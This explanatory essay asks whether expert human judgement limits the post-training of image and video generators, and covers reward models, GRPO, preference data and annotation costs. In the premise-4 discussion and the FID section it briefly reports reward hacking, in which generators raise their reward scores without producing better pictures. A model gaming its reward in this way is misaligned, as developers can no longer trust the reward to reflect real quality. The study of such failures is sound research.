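# Is expert judgement a limit on training image and video generators?

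## How image and video generators are trained and where human judgement enters

An image or video generator is a computer model that produces a picture or clip from a written request (the prompt). Developers build one in two broad phases. First, they train it on an enormous collection of captioned images or videos, from which it learns to draw most of what the collection contains. Then they adjust it so that its outputs come closer to what people want, which requires a way to tell better outputs from worse ones. In most systems, that standard comes directly or indirectly from people who compared two outputs and picked one.

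As generators improve, they make fewer mistakes that anyone would notice, such as a face with three eyes. Fewer people can judge whether the lettering on a poster is well placed, or whether a film editor would keep a given camera move. The supply of expert judgement, meaning evaluation by someone with professional or community knowledge of the kind of work being judged, may therefore limit how good generators can become.

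### What the first stage teaches

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models, two closely related kinds. Both turn random noise into pictures, and both acquire the skill from real pictures that the training procedure has deliberately spoiled. Take the flow version, as Liu, Liu and colleagues set it out in *Flow-GRPO* (2025). The procedure picks a real image x0 and a field of pure noise x1 and mixes them:

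xt = (1 − t) · x0 + t · x1

Here t ranges from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise), so at t = 0.3 the mixture is 70% image and 30% noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and estimates v = x1 − x0, the direction from the image to the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate over many images and values of t. To generate a new image, the model starts from noise and follows the estimated direction backwards in small steps (40 by default in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the open model that Liu and colleagues used). A diffusion model differs mainly in that its network estimates the noise in the mixture. Video generators apply the same method to clips.

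This procedure does not measure image quality. The error falls as the network gets better at predicting what captioned images look like, and those images include dull snapshots, garish advertisements and watermarked product photographs. A network that matched the data perfectly would produce dull snapshots as often as they appear in it. The squared error also does not weight mistakes by how much they matter to a viewer. It adds up errors across the whole picture, so a sixth finger, which covers a small patch, may add less to the total than a slightly wrong tint across a large sky.

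Developers reduce the problem by cleaning the data. For HunyuanImage 3.0, Tencent started with more than 10 billion images and kept less than half, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). Many teams also write fuller captions for the images they keep, using a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images or video together with text and answers in text. But filtering only removes images, and the generator still learns to imitate those that remain.

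### Post-training

The first large-scale stage is called pre-training. Post-training follows it and aims to make outputs better by some judged standard. The survey compares ten technical reports on image generators from April 2025 to April 2026, and all ten describe the same sequence: pre-training, continued training on cleaner images at higher resolution, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the generator still learns by imitation, but from a much smaller set of examples selected by people or strong models. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces its own pictures, something scores them, and the training procedure shifts the generator towards producing pictures like those that scored well.

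In *Wan-Image* (2026), Alibaba's Wan team reports training a model with 713,000 steps of pre-training, 223,000 of continued training and 13,000 of supervised fine-tuning. The team says the model still did not consistently meet users' expectations after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then raised its win score in the company's comparisons by 15% to 50%, depending on the task.

According to the survey, fine-tuning on more labelled examples eventually stops improving visual quality and adherence to the prompt. Two pictures may both fit a caption while one has better light, and the caption doesn't record that difference. The survey's claim is a generalisation rather than a measurement, though Wan-Image's history fits it. Developers of video generators divide the work between training stages in much the same way. In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026), supervised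 fine-tuning only has to remove gross and frequent failures, which gives reinforcement learning a stable starting point. Reinforcement learning then addresses subjective quality.

### Why the older automatic scores will not do

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how good an output is. Image research has had automatic scores for years, and it would be convenient if one of them worked as the reward.

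The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. An older image classifier, Inception, turns every image into a list of numbers. For each set one computes the mean of these lists, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. With g for the generated set, r for the real one and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal,

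FID = ‖μg − μr‖² + tr(Σg) + tr(Σr) − 2 tr[(Σr^½ Σg Σr^½)^½]

The first term is the squared distance between the two means, and the rest is zero when the two sets have the same covariance. A single picture has no covariance, so FID cannot score pictures individually. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated radiology images, lists this among the metric's main faults.

Researchers have found ways to use FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images, as a training reward. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a leave-one-out FID, which compares the distance with and without a given image. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) proposes swapping a few new images, 1% of the total, into a reference set and rewarding the group by the resulting FID. *Learning to Generate in the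 Right Order* (2026) bases the reward on an image's marginal effect on the FID of the current outputs, so the same image can earn a different reward later in training, when the other outputs have changed. Such rewards may help a generator cover the variety of its data, but they are poorly suited to deciding whether one poster is better than another.

A good FID does not guarantee good pictures either. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier work in which diffusion models did worse on photographs of faces by FID than in the judgement of human viewers. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) shows that recent generators even beat real photographs on FID for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. But when the distance is averaged over six ways of representing an image, the strongest generators remain far from real photographs. Training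 directly on such a distance can also lead to what *AdvFD* (2026) calls "Fréchet hacking", in which the generator improves quickly on the statistics in the reward and much more slowly on others.

CLIPScore has the opposite strengths. It relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt into two lists of numbers, and the score is higher the more closely the lists point in the same direction. Because each picture gets its own score, researchers can use CLIPScore as a training reward, and it is one of the baseline rewards in *Pref-GRPO* (2025). But it measures how well the image matches the text and little else. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) makes the same criticism of CLIP-type rewards in general. A picture of a five-legged cat on a sofa can still score well for the prompt "a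 cat on a sofa".

*Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) tested a weighted sum of FID and CLIPScore, with the weights fitted to one collection of captioned photographs. On another collection, the sum reached a rank accuracy of only 30% against human choices, lower than either score alone.

Mathematics and programming are easier to train for because a program can check the output without human judgement. It can compare a final answer with the correct one or run code against tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers use such verifiable rewards to improve language models on these tasks.

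Some properties of a picture can be scored by rule in the same way. Liu and colleagues used an object detector to reward correct counts. If the prompt asks for four apples and the picture shows five, the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For lettering, they counted wrong characters. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark of counts, colours and positions, and from 59% to 92% on lettering. They trained and tested with the same kind of check, but on different prompts. They had no rule for a picture's general appeal, so they used PickScore, a scoring model based on many human choices.

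### From human choices to a reward

Such choices come as preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for one prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. The format is common because people tend to be more reliable when they compare two pictures than when they score one picture out of ten. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model to predict the score or preference that a person would give.

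The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives output A the score sA and output B the score sB, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 0.73, so it predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions.

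To fit the model, developers compare the formula's predictions with recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to it. If A scores one point higher than B and the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. After enough pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the voters' choices.

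The scores depend on who votes. Suppose every typographer prefers poster A, everyone else prefers poster B, and one voter in ten is a typographer. The best-fitting probability for A is then 10%, which puts its score 2.2 points below B's. The formula uses a single scale of merit and doesn't account for the typographers' greater knowledge of type. Expertise can enter the reward only through the choice of voters or through a weighting that the developer adds.

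Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on about 5 million votes from the public. The votes come from Arena, which employs most of the team and has an interest in showing that votes are useful because its business is human evaluation of AI models.

The same work uses a second kind of scorer, a VLM judge, which is a vision-language model prompted to compare, score or check outputs. An existing VLM can do this without training on preference pairs. Ban and colleagues broke each prompt into yes/no questions (is the requested object there? does it have the requested colour?), had a VLM answer them for every generated image, and used the share of favourable answers as a reward.

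### One step of post-training, with numbers

Once the developer has a reward, they can use it to change the generator. The usual aim, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states it, is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the divergence between the new generator's outputs and the old one's. The penalty limits how far the generator drifts from the old one as training raises the reward. When Liu and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore without the penalty, its pictures lost their variety.

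A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each picture's score with the scores of other pictures made from the same prompt. For example, given the prompt "a heron in a flooded car park at dawn", the generator produces four pictures, each from different noise, and the reward model scores them. The scores in this example are invented.

| Picture | Score | Score minus the mean of 5 | Divided by the spread of 1.58 | Effect of the update |
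|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +2 | +1.26 | much more likely |
| B | 6 | +1 | +0.63 | more likely |
| C | 4 | −1 | −0.63 | less likely |
| D | 3 | −2 | −1.26 | much less likely |

Subtracting the mean removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty. Outputs showing herons in car parks may generally score badly, but the update should still favour the best of them. Dividing by the spread (the standard deviation) puts all prompts on a common scale.

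An ordinary flow model turns a given field of noise into exactly one picture, so it has no probabilities for training to adjust. Liu and colleagues therefore add a little randomness to every step without changing the overall distribution of pictures. Each step then has a definite probability. The update raises the probability of the steps that led to A and B, lowers it for C and D, and limits how much any single update can change. The procedure then repeats with four new pictures for another prompt.

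If the four scores were instead 5.02, 5.01, 4.99 and 4.98, the mean would still be 5 and the spread would be a hundred times smaller, so the last column would be the same. A difference that the reward model can barely detect therefore changes the generator as much as an obvious one. When all the pictures in a group are good, the update depends on whether the scorer judges small differences correctly.

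People cannot do this scoring fast enough to keep up with training. The *Pref-GRPO* experiments used 5,000 prompts with eight pictures each, or 40,000 pictures to score in a single pass. Human judgement therefore has to be supplied beforehand, through a reward model or a substitute for one.

Direct preference optimisation is a widely used method that learns from preference pairs without a reward model. Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image generators in 2024 as Diffusion-DPO. It adds noise to both pictures in a pair and compares how well the generator in training and a frozen earlier copy estimate that noise. It then adjusts the generator so that, relative to the copy, its error shrinks on the preferred picture and grows on the rejected one. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that this amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry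 model whose scores are the generator's own probabilities measured against the copy's. The method avoids the drawbacks that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists for training with a reward model, chiefly instability and the need to run several large models at once. But it learns from a fixed set of pairs, which a person or an automated system still has to judge.

### The argument for a limit

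From these mechanics one can construct an argument that expert judgement limits the progress of generators. It has four premises.

1. Further gains need judged outputs, because imitation of captioned data has run its course.
2. As outputs improve, only experts can still tell better from worse.
3. Experts are too few, or their time costs too much, to judge outputs in the quantity that training needs.
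4. The substitutes (reward models, VLM judges, programmed checks) fall short of expert judgement.

The argument is reconstructed from claims that different researchers make separately, and it needs all four premises. If ordinary viewers can still see the differences that matter, the scarcity of experts does not limit progress. If a machine can replace the expert, progress will continue even if the other three premises are true.

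Premise 1 has the most explicit support. The survey calls reinforcement learning indispensable at the frontier for this reason, and the Wan team added it for the same reason after nearly a million steps of other training. Ban and colleagues write that the effectiveness of recent post-training methods "critically depends on the rewards". None of this shows that the judge must be a person. Liu and colleagues, for example, used a program to judge object counts and lettering.

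Premise 2, that only experts can still tell the difference, is the only one these papers do not assert. The Wan team comes nearest, with a data pipeline that includes "aesthetic expert training and annotation". The survey describes a last phase of fine-tuning on 100,000 to 1 million expert-curated examples and says this small set has a disproportionate effect on what users notice. Both suggest that developers find experts useful, which is a much weaker claim than premise 2.

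For premise 3, Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, call it "impractical" to collect feedback from people of any kind during training, and give this as the reason for using reward models instead. If 40,000 pictures per pass are too many for paid crowd workers, they are certainly too many for art directors, so the remark supports the premise for scoring during training. It does not address whether developers could collect a modest number of expert judgements once and train a reward model on them.

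On premise 4, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the word "bottleneck" in *VisionReward*, which presents a reward model for images and video, to describe the difficulty of developing effective visual reward models. Others identify more specific weaknesses. Ban and colleagues found that votes alone are insufficient as a reward, because they reflect broad appeal and largely miss details such as whether every requested object is present. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that widely used reward models share a blind spot. Kim and Sim add that a generator's reward can rise while its pictures get no better, a problem called reward hacking.

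These criticisms are of reward models, mostly ones trained on the judgements of ordinary voters and annotators. A reward model may fail because those people could not see a fault, in which case experts would help. It may also fail because it did not learn to detect faults that they did see, and more experts would do little about that. Or training may have pushed the generator towards faulty outputs of a kind no voter had been shown, and experts would help only if somebody showed them those outputs.

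## Who counts as an expert, what their judgement costs and how much has been collected

Researchers use the word "expert" for people with very different knowledge, so whether experts are too few or too expensive depends on which people they mean. Roughly four groups judge generators' outputs.

Ordinary users vote on pairs of outputs, often for prompts they typed themselves. Trained crowd workers follow written guidelines and judge outputs for large batches of other people's prompts, for a wage. Researchers and students know how generators usually fail, and they learn the scoring sheet in a short training session. Working professionals, such as graphic designers and film editors, make the kind of thing they are judging, and clients pay them for it.

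Only the professionals are clearly experts in the kind of work they are judging. A researcher who has watched thousands of generated clips also has expertise, but in how those clips go wrong. This helps them spot a hand that melts into a table, but is less useful for deciding whether a cut comes too early.

### "Experts" in recent studies

*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a video generator can correctly continue a scene from a starting picture and an instruction. Its companion set of human preferences, WorldRewardBench, contains about 6,000 pairs that the paper describes as "expert-annotated". The ratings behind these pairs came from fifteen volunteers. Some did research on video generation or its evaluation, others had practical experience of using video generators, and all had one hour of training.

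An hour is probably enough for much of this task. One example in the paper is an apple that should fall from a branch but accelerates upwards, which people can notice without a degree. But the benchmark also has categories such as experimental science and quantitative mathematics, where people need to know the subject as well as the scoring sheet.

*MSAVBench* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2026) evaluates generated videos with several shots and sound. Thirty people compared whole videos, and ten more compared them on narrower points such as narrative coherence. All forty were full-time AI-generation researchers and aesthetic-quality annotators. The six "domain experts" who had earlier designed the categories and cut 2,200 draft scripts to 286 were also full-time researchers, with graduate degrees in computer vision, multimedia or audio signal processing. The scripts specify shot scales, camera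 angles and transitions. Wei and colleagues conclude that current systems are far from "director-level" generation, but the judges they describe include no directors or film editors.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fifteen people who built SQUARE-Bench, a test of how well vision-language models (VLMs) assess generated images, as "trained human annotators" in the main text and "human experts" in the appendix. The appendix credits them with professional experience in photography, AI-generated images and visual-quality evaluation. They were paid about $10 an hour, which is closer to a crowd worker's pay than a photographer's. The study's headline finding is that the best VLMs already outperform the individual human expert. The experts in that comparison were five other people, who first practised on similar examples. Readers who take "expert" to mean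 a senior professional, such as an art director, will greatly overestimate what the result shows.

The clearest contrast is in graphic design. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) hired ten designers with four to ten years of experience through Contra, an online network for creative professionals. Contra selected them based on their profiles and earlier client work, and their specialities included brand design, art direction and advertising. In pilot interviews, designers from the same pool named the qualities they consider separately when they look at a design. These became the study's criteria, which include typography, colour harmony and visual hierarchy. Someone with an hour's training can apply such criteria but would have trouble coming up with them. Three of the paper's authors work for Contra, which sells evaluation by its members, so the firm had a commercial reason to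 want the study done.

Using "expert" loosely isn't dishonest, since a benchmark of falling apples doesn't need a film editor as a judge. But a machine's agreement with "experts" in one study is little evidence of its agreement with designers or editors, and a shortage of one kind of judge need not mean a shortage of another.

### The collections so far

The table compares some recent collections. The Arena figure comes from Ban and colleagues and the DesignPref figure from Zhu and colleagues. The totals for TASTE and MSAVBench follow from the two studies' designs.

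| Collection | What people judged | Who judged | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | images | members of the public | about 5 million votes |
| TASTE | graphic designs | 10 designers | 21,600 comparisons |
| DesignPref | user-interface designs | 20 designers | 12,000 comparisons |
| SQUARE-Bench | images | 15 trained annotators or "experts" | about 18,000 questions with answers |
| WorldRewardBench | video clips | 15 researchers and experienced users | 5,969 pairs derived from ratings |
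| MSAVBench | videos of several shots with sound | 40 researchers and aesthetic-quality annotators | 2,280 comparisons |

The two collections of working designers' judgements total 33,600 comparisons, less than 1% of Arena's votes. DesignPref's owners had not released its data when Zhu and colleagues wrote, so outside researchers could train on only the 21,600 comparisons in the other collection. Neither video collection in the table relied on professional filmmakers.

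Most of the older public collections consist of photograph-like images. Zhu and colleagues list the ones researchers commonly use to train and test reward models, including ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic, HPSv2 and HPSv3. They object that developers now judge posters and logos by preferences people formed about photograph-like images. The largest set whose size they give, MHP, has about 918,000 pairwise judgements on four separate aspects of an image.

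These older sets differ in ways that limit what anyone can learn from them about expertise. Pick-a-Pic gathers choices from real users. For HPSv2 and HPSv3, one annotator judged each training pair, and only a small test set has several opinions on the same pair. With only one judgement, nobody can tell whether an odd choice was a mistake or a minority taste. ImageReward's public release doesn't record who made each ranking, so if one annotator were a typographer, a developer could not find her rankings and give them more weight.

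Dataset size is also a poor guide to effort. ImageReward's annotators ranked between four and nine images for each prompt. Ranking four images produces 6 pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so an annotator who ranks about twice as many images can appear to have done six times as much work.

WorldRewardBench derives its preference pairs from separate ratings of each video. At least two people rated each of 1,432 videos from 1 to 5 on reasoning, consistency over time and visual appeal. Wu and colleagues averaged the ratings, weighted them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and counted the video with the higher total as preferred. If one video averages 5, 3 and 3 and another averages 3, 4 and 4, the first is preferred by 3.8 to 3.6, but with equal weights the two would tie. In close cases like this, the recorded preference depends as much on the formula as on the experts' ratings.

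The published sets are only part of what exists, because developers also buy judgements privately and collect them from their own staff. According to the August 2026 Fast Company Middle East article *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*, the design-software company Figma trains models on examples its own designers picked out as "great" or "good". Krea, which makes image and video tools for professionals, gets feedback on the quality and accuracy of its pictures from the architecture firm Henning Larsen, which in return gets an image generator trained on its field. No one outside these companies knows how many judgements such arrangements produce, so a small public total is weak evidence that experts are hard to get.

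### The price of a comparison

Ben Huffman, Contra's co-founder and chief executive, told Fast Company Middle East that designers, writers, video editors and others at the high end of their fields can earn around $50 to $250 an hour for this work. The designers in the TASTE study received a flat fee that averaged about $90 an hour. Zhao and colleagues paid their judges $10 an hour, so the highest of these rates is 25 times the lowest.

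TASTE reports enough detail to work out the cost of a single judgement from an hourly rate. The study used nine criteria with 80 prompts each. Four generators each produced one design per prompt, and five designers each compared the four designs in all six possible pairs. One group of five designers covered four of the criteria in about 13 hours each, and another group of five covered the other five criteria in about 16 hours each.

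Comparisons: 9 × 80 × 5 × 6 = 21,600

Hours: (5 × 13) + (5 × 16) = 145

Time per comparison: 145 × 3,600 / 21,600 ≈ 24 seconds

Cost per comparison: 145 × $90 / 21,600 ≈ $0.60

The 24 seconds per comparison include the time the designers spent learning the task. The figure is consistent with the instructions, which allowed up to 20 seconds for reading a prompt and suggested about two minutes for judging the designs. That makes 140 seconds for six comparisons, or about 23 seconds each.

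A comparison from a designer on $90 an hour cost only sixty cents, mainly because the designer just had to click. Tasks that take more work can cost more even when the pay is lower. For SQUARE-Bench, Zhao and colleagues spent about $15,000 on roughly 18,000 questions. About 31% of these ask whether a picture is real or generated, and their answers came from the picture's known origin. A person wrote each of the other 12,400 or so, and at least three others checked it. These cost about $1.20 each, twice as much as a designer's comparison, although the annotators earned $10 an hour.

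At the TASTE rate, a million comparisons would take about 6,700 hours and cost about $600,000. A collection as large as Arena's, with 5 million comparisons, would take about 34,000 hours and cost about $3 million. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time, and then two change together.

| Assumption | Cost of judging 5 million pairs |
|---|---|
| As in TASTE, with one opinion per pair | $3.0 million |
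| Pay of $250 an hour | $8.4 million |
| One minute per comparison instead of 24 seconds | $7.5 million |
| Five opinions per pair | $15 million |
| Five opinions per pair and one minute for each | $38 million |

The longer time is for video. Scripts in MSAVBench default to 15 seconds, so a judge spends 30 seconds watching two videos once before deciding. Zhu and colleagues collected five opinions per pair, and the designers agreed with one another only moderately, so a single opinion would be a noisy guide to what designers in general prefer.

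All these figures cover only the judges' pay. A buyer also has to pay for finding and screening the experts, running pilots, building the interface, generating the images and checking the work. Nick Heiner, who heads reinforcement learning at the data company Surge, describes arrangements in which one set of experts does the work, another reviews it, and a further process reviews the reviewers. These additional costs could easily double the bill, though neither Surge nor Contra has published figures that would show this.

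Expert judgement is also a recurring cost. TASTE records which posters designers prefer from four generators released between December 2025 and February 2026, but later generators will make different posters with different faults. Some of what a reward model learns from the old pairs will carry over, but a developer who wants judgements of current outputs has to buy new ones.

### Money, people or coverage

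Even so, these sums are modest for a company that trains frontier models. Taste Labs, a start-up that collects expert judgements of design, has raised $18.5 million, six times the basic estimate for 5 million comparisons. The cost of experts therefore looks like a weak explanation for what holds back the leading developers, at least for judgements that take a few seconds. A university group could not afford the same estimate, which may explain why the public collections of professionals' judgements are so small.

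The number of people needed is a more serious concern, but it also looks manageable. The TASTE designers worked 14.5 hours each on average. At that workload, 34,000 hours would require about 2,300 designers, and five opinions per pair would require about 11,600. By its own count, Contra has a network of more than 1.7 million creative professionals, so even the larger number is under 1% of its members, though membership doesn't prove skill. Fewer designers would be needed if each worked longer. If 500 of them worked half-time for a year, at roughly 1,000 hours each, they would supply 500,000 hours, more than enough for the most expensive row of the table.

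The remaining limitation is the range of work and languages covered. The TASTE prompts concern presentations, flyers, logos and similar work, and all ten designers work mainly in English. Their choices are probably a good guide to English-language flyers, but may not be reliable for Japanese lettering and don't help in judging the pacing of a film trailer.

Castello Branco (2026), in *Ending AI Slop*, a talk to AI engineers, adds that the right answer within a single field depends on the audience and the year. A slide that suits a start-up can be wrong for a finance firm, and a design that looks right today may not have looked right five years ago. She also points out that two people can prefer different styles without either being mistaken. If a developer pools their choices, the difference looks like noise, and a design halfway between the two styles may please neither person. She proposes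 storing a description of each judge's preferences with the judgements, but reports no training results for this.

Covering more fields need not be expensive either. Fifty collections the size of TASTE, each in a different craft, would cost about $650,000 in pay and occupy 500 professionals for two days each. Someone would still have to decide which fifty crafts matter, recognise a good judge in each, write criteria that people in the craft accept, and collect new judgements when fashions change. A narrow craft may also have few people worth asking. Professional time in general is fairly easy to buy, so if expert judgement is scarce, the shortage is probably of the right judgement about particular kinds of work. This cost estimate leaves open whether 21,600 comparisons per craft would be enough to train on.

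Castello Branco also suggests reducing the need for experts by turning part of what a designer checks into explicit rules. For example, a company's brand fixes its colours, typefaces and spacing, so an automated check can compare a new page against them. Experts would then judge only what is hard to write as rules, such as style, fit and creativity. She offers this as a way to design training tasks and has not reported how much expert time it saves.

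### The firms that sell expert judgement

Much of the public information about this market comes from companies that sell in it. Surge helps frontier laboratories with post-training, and its judges include poets and other published writers. Contra launched Contra Labs in 2026 to connect its members with developers who want feedback on model outputs. Taste Labs, which Castello Branco founded, says it works with over a thousand experts across different media and styles. Arena is in the same business but relies on the general public.

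All of them gain if developers believe that human judgement is valuable and hard to replace. The three that supply specialists gain further if developers believe that ordinary judges are not good enough. Castello Branco holds that human taste is still ahead of VLM judges and their text-only equivalents in the most subjective matters, and that a little careful expert data beats a lot of careless data. She gives no numbers for either claim. She also concedes that her company's work with frontier laboratories doesn't always show how a particular batch of data affected the model, which a seller has little reason to invent. If the supplier cannot always tell, outsiders have reason to be cautious about claims that expert judgements produced a given improvement.

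Heiner concedes that the outcome depends on the taste of the experts and also on that of the people who manage the data and lead the post-training. Those managers and leads choose the experts, write the instructions and decide whose choices count for more. A company could hire excellent designers and still get a poor reward model by asking them the wrong questions.

The people who run these firms disagree about whether models can be given taste. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder and chief executive, thinks it "inevitable that we will get models with taste very soon". He says the laboratories teach models one supposedly human quality after another, including creativity and serendipity, and the models improve at all of them every few months. Huffman accepts that models improve when they learn from preference data, but says they will never make something new that is truly tasteful, because "they just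 don't have a pulse".

Chen describes a trend that someone could measure, though he has published no measurements of it. Huffman's reason is an assertion about what taste is, and no experiment on preference data could refute it. Each position also suits its holder's business. Chen's view implies that a laboratory should buy expert judgements now because they work, while Huffman's implies that it should keep buying them indefinitely. Huffman expects the evaluation of creative work to become a huge job category. Surge intends to keep experts involved even if Chen's prediction comes true. Heiner argues that a system built to serve people needs people to say what they want from it.

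Neither Chen's view nor Huffman's supports the idea that a shortage of experts limits progress. Chen thinks developers can buy expert input and that models are learning from it quickly, while Huffman thinks models will fall short however many experts take part.

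## Reward models trained on human preferences

The better a reward model learns from preference pairs, the more each purchased judgement is worth, and the more likely it is that a collection as small as TASTE's 21,600 comparisons is large enough to train on.

### From image-text encoders to vision-language models

Most reward models for images have an encoder, which turns the picture and its prompt into lists of numbers, and a small network (the head), which reduces those lists to one score. Training fits these scores to people's choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers start with an encoder trained on captioned images. It can already detect a hand or a sunset, so training on people's choices only has to link what it detects to what people prefer.

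In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built one of the first general reward models trained on human preferences. Their encoder, a fairly small image-text model called BLIP, soon began to memorise the training pairs, so they froze some of its layers. On 6,399 comparisons kept out of training, ImageReward matched the human choice 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for BLIP without preference training, 54.8% for plain CLIP similarity and 50% for guessing.

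They also varied the amount of data. With 1,000 prompts, or about 15,000 pairs at their average of 15 per prompt, accuracy was 63.1%. Using eight times as many prompts raised it by only two percentage points. A collection of TASTE's size might therefore supply most of what a model like this can learn. But these were general preferences about pictures from early image generators, and learning fine distinctions in typography may take more pairs.

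The two other standard scorers of 2023 both adapt CLIP. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes PickScore, which learned from choices that users made in a web app. A user wrote a prompt and picked one of two pictures, and the app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced HPSv2, which learned from nearly 800,000 choices between pictures from a wider range of sources.

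In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a full vision-language model, because they considered the older encoders weaker at extracting features from images and text together. They also added high-quality photographs to the training pairs. Earlier collections were mostly pictures from older generators, so a scorer trained on them had few very good pictures to learn from.

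HPSv3 also differs in how it handles doubtful votes, which may be slips or close calls. The ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty treats every vote as equally reliable. HPSv3 gives each picture a mean score and a spread, and averages the predicted probability over the range of scores they describe. Suppose picture A's mean is two points above picture B's. With no spread, the model predicts that a person will pick A 88% of the time, and a vote for B carries a penalty of 2.1. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the prediction falls to about 73% and the penalty to 1.3, so an unexpected vote changes the model less.

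On three sets of human choices, HPSv3's accuracy was 72.8%, 76.9% and 85.4%. Differences this large between test sets are common. Xu later led the work on VisionReward, which scores both images and video. The VisionReward paper compares it with the older models. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each scorer predicted, leaving out ties in the last three columns.

| Scorer | Images, HPDv2 | Images, MonetBench | Clips of up to 2 seconds, GenAI-Bench | Clips of 6 seconds, MonetBench |
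|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 56.5 | 72.1 | 58.4 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 57.6 | 75.4 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 73.0 | 62.5 |
| VideoScore | 76.8 | 52.5 | 71.4 | 54.9 |
| VisionReward | 81.7 | 59.5 | 74.4 | 72.1 |

HPSv2 was trained on the HPDv2 collection, and VisionReward was trained partly on it. HPSv2 predicts 83.3% of the human choices in HPDv2 but only 55.6% of those on the images in MonetBench, a test that the VisionReward team built. VisionReward scores highest on those images, but its two-point lead over PickScore is within sampling error because there are only 500 image pairs.

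The MonetBench images all came from one generator, SDXL, so the two pictures in a pair probably differ less than pictures from a mixture of generators. Post-training is similar because the reward model has to rank several outputs of one generator for one prompt. Accuracies of 55% to 60% may therefore be a better guide to a scorer's usefulness in training than the 80% it reaches on its own dataset.

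### What to ask the judges

A pairwise choice doesn't record why someone preferred one output or by how much. A rating on a scale does record how far apart two outputs are, but one person's 3 may be another's 4. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, point to the ratings used to train VideoScore, an earlier video scorer. In one trial, agreement between annotators had a kappa below 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

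Lian and colleagues prefer yes/no questions about a single video, such as whether its subject is free of deformities, to comparisons between two videos. When they had five people label the same videos both ways, the annotators agreed 77% of the time on the yes/no questions and 55% of the time on the comparisons.

Much of that gap comes from the number of possible answers. The published statistics imply that chance alone would produce about 55% agreement on pass or fail and 30% on the comparisons, so the comparisons must have allowed at least a third answer, such as a tie. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still higher for pass or fail, at 0.49 against 0.35.

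VisionReward extends the yes/no question to a long checklist. Annotators answered narrow questions about 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, such as whether the main subject is prominent or whether a hand has serious errors, and their answers were consistent about 89% of the time. Xu and colleagues then trained a vision-language model to give the same answers, with 61 questions for images and 64 for videos. To combine the answers, they took pairs for which people had recorded an overall preference and used logistic regression to estimate how much each question counts:

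R = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wN·aN

Here R is the reward, each a is the answer to a question (1 for yes, 0 for no), and each w is that question's weight. The regression is a Bradley-Terry model in which the scores come from the checklist. The procedure sets negative weights to zero and skips questions about hands when a picture has no hands.

For example, pictures A and B might both show the lighthouse for the prompt "a lighthouse in fog", but only B has a prominent main subject (weight 0.131) and avoids monotony (0.211). B then scores 0.342 higher than A, which the formula converts to a 58% chance that a person picks B. If B didn't show the lighthouse, it would lose the 2.354 points for matching the prompt, and its chance would fall to 12%.

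Matching the prompt has more weight than all the other image questions combined, whose weights total about 2.24. The questions on whether the colours, lighting and background are beautiful, and whether the objects are well coordinated, all have a weight of zero. People may still have considered these qualities, because the questions overlap and the regression may have attributed their effect to a related question. But a generator trained on this reward gets no direct reward for more beautiful lighting, which a photographer would probably care about.

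These weights reflect the choices of ordinary annotators, and a developer could fit new ones to the choices of designers. The regression needs little data. It reached 77.6% on HPDv2 with 200 pairs and 81.3% with 4,000, after which more pairs made no difference. At TASTE's rate of sixty cents per comparison, 4,000 would cost about $2,400. Xu and colleagues did not try this with professionals, and it could work only if the checklist covers what designers notice and the model answers it correctly. The model was right only 26% of the time on whether the hands in a picture are essentially correct.

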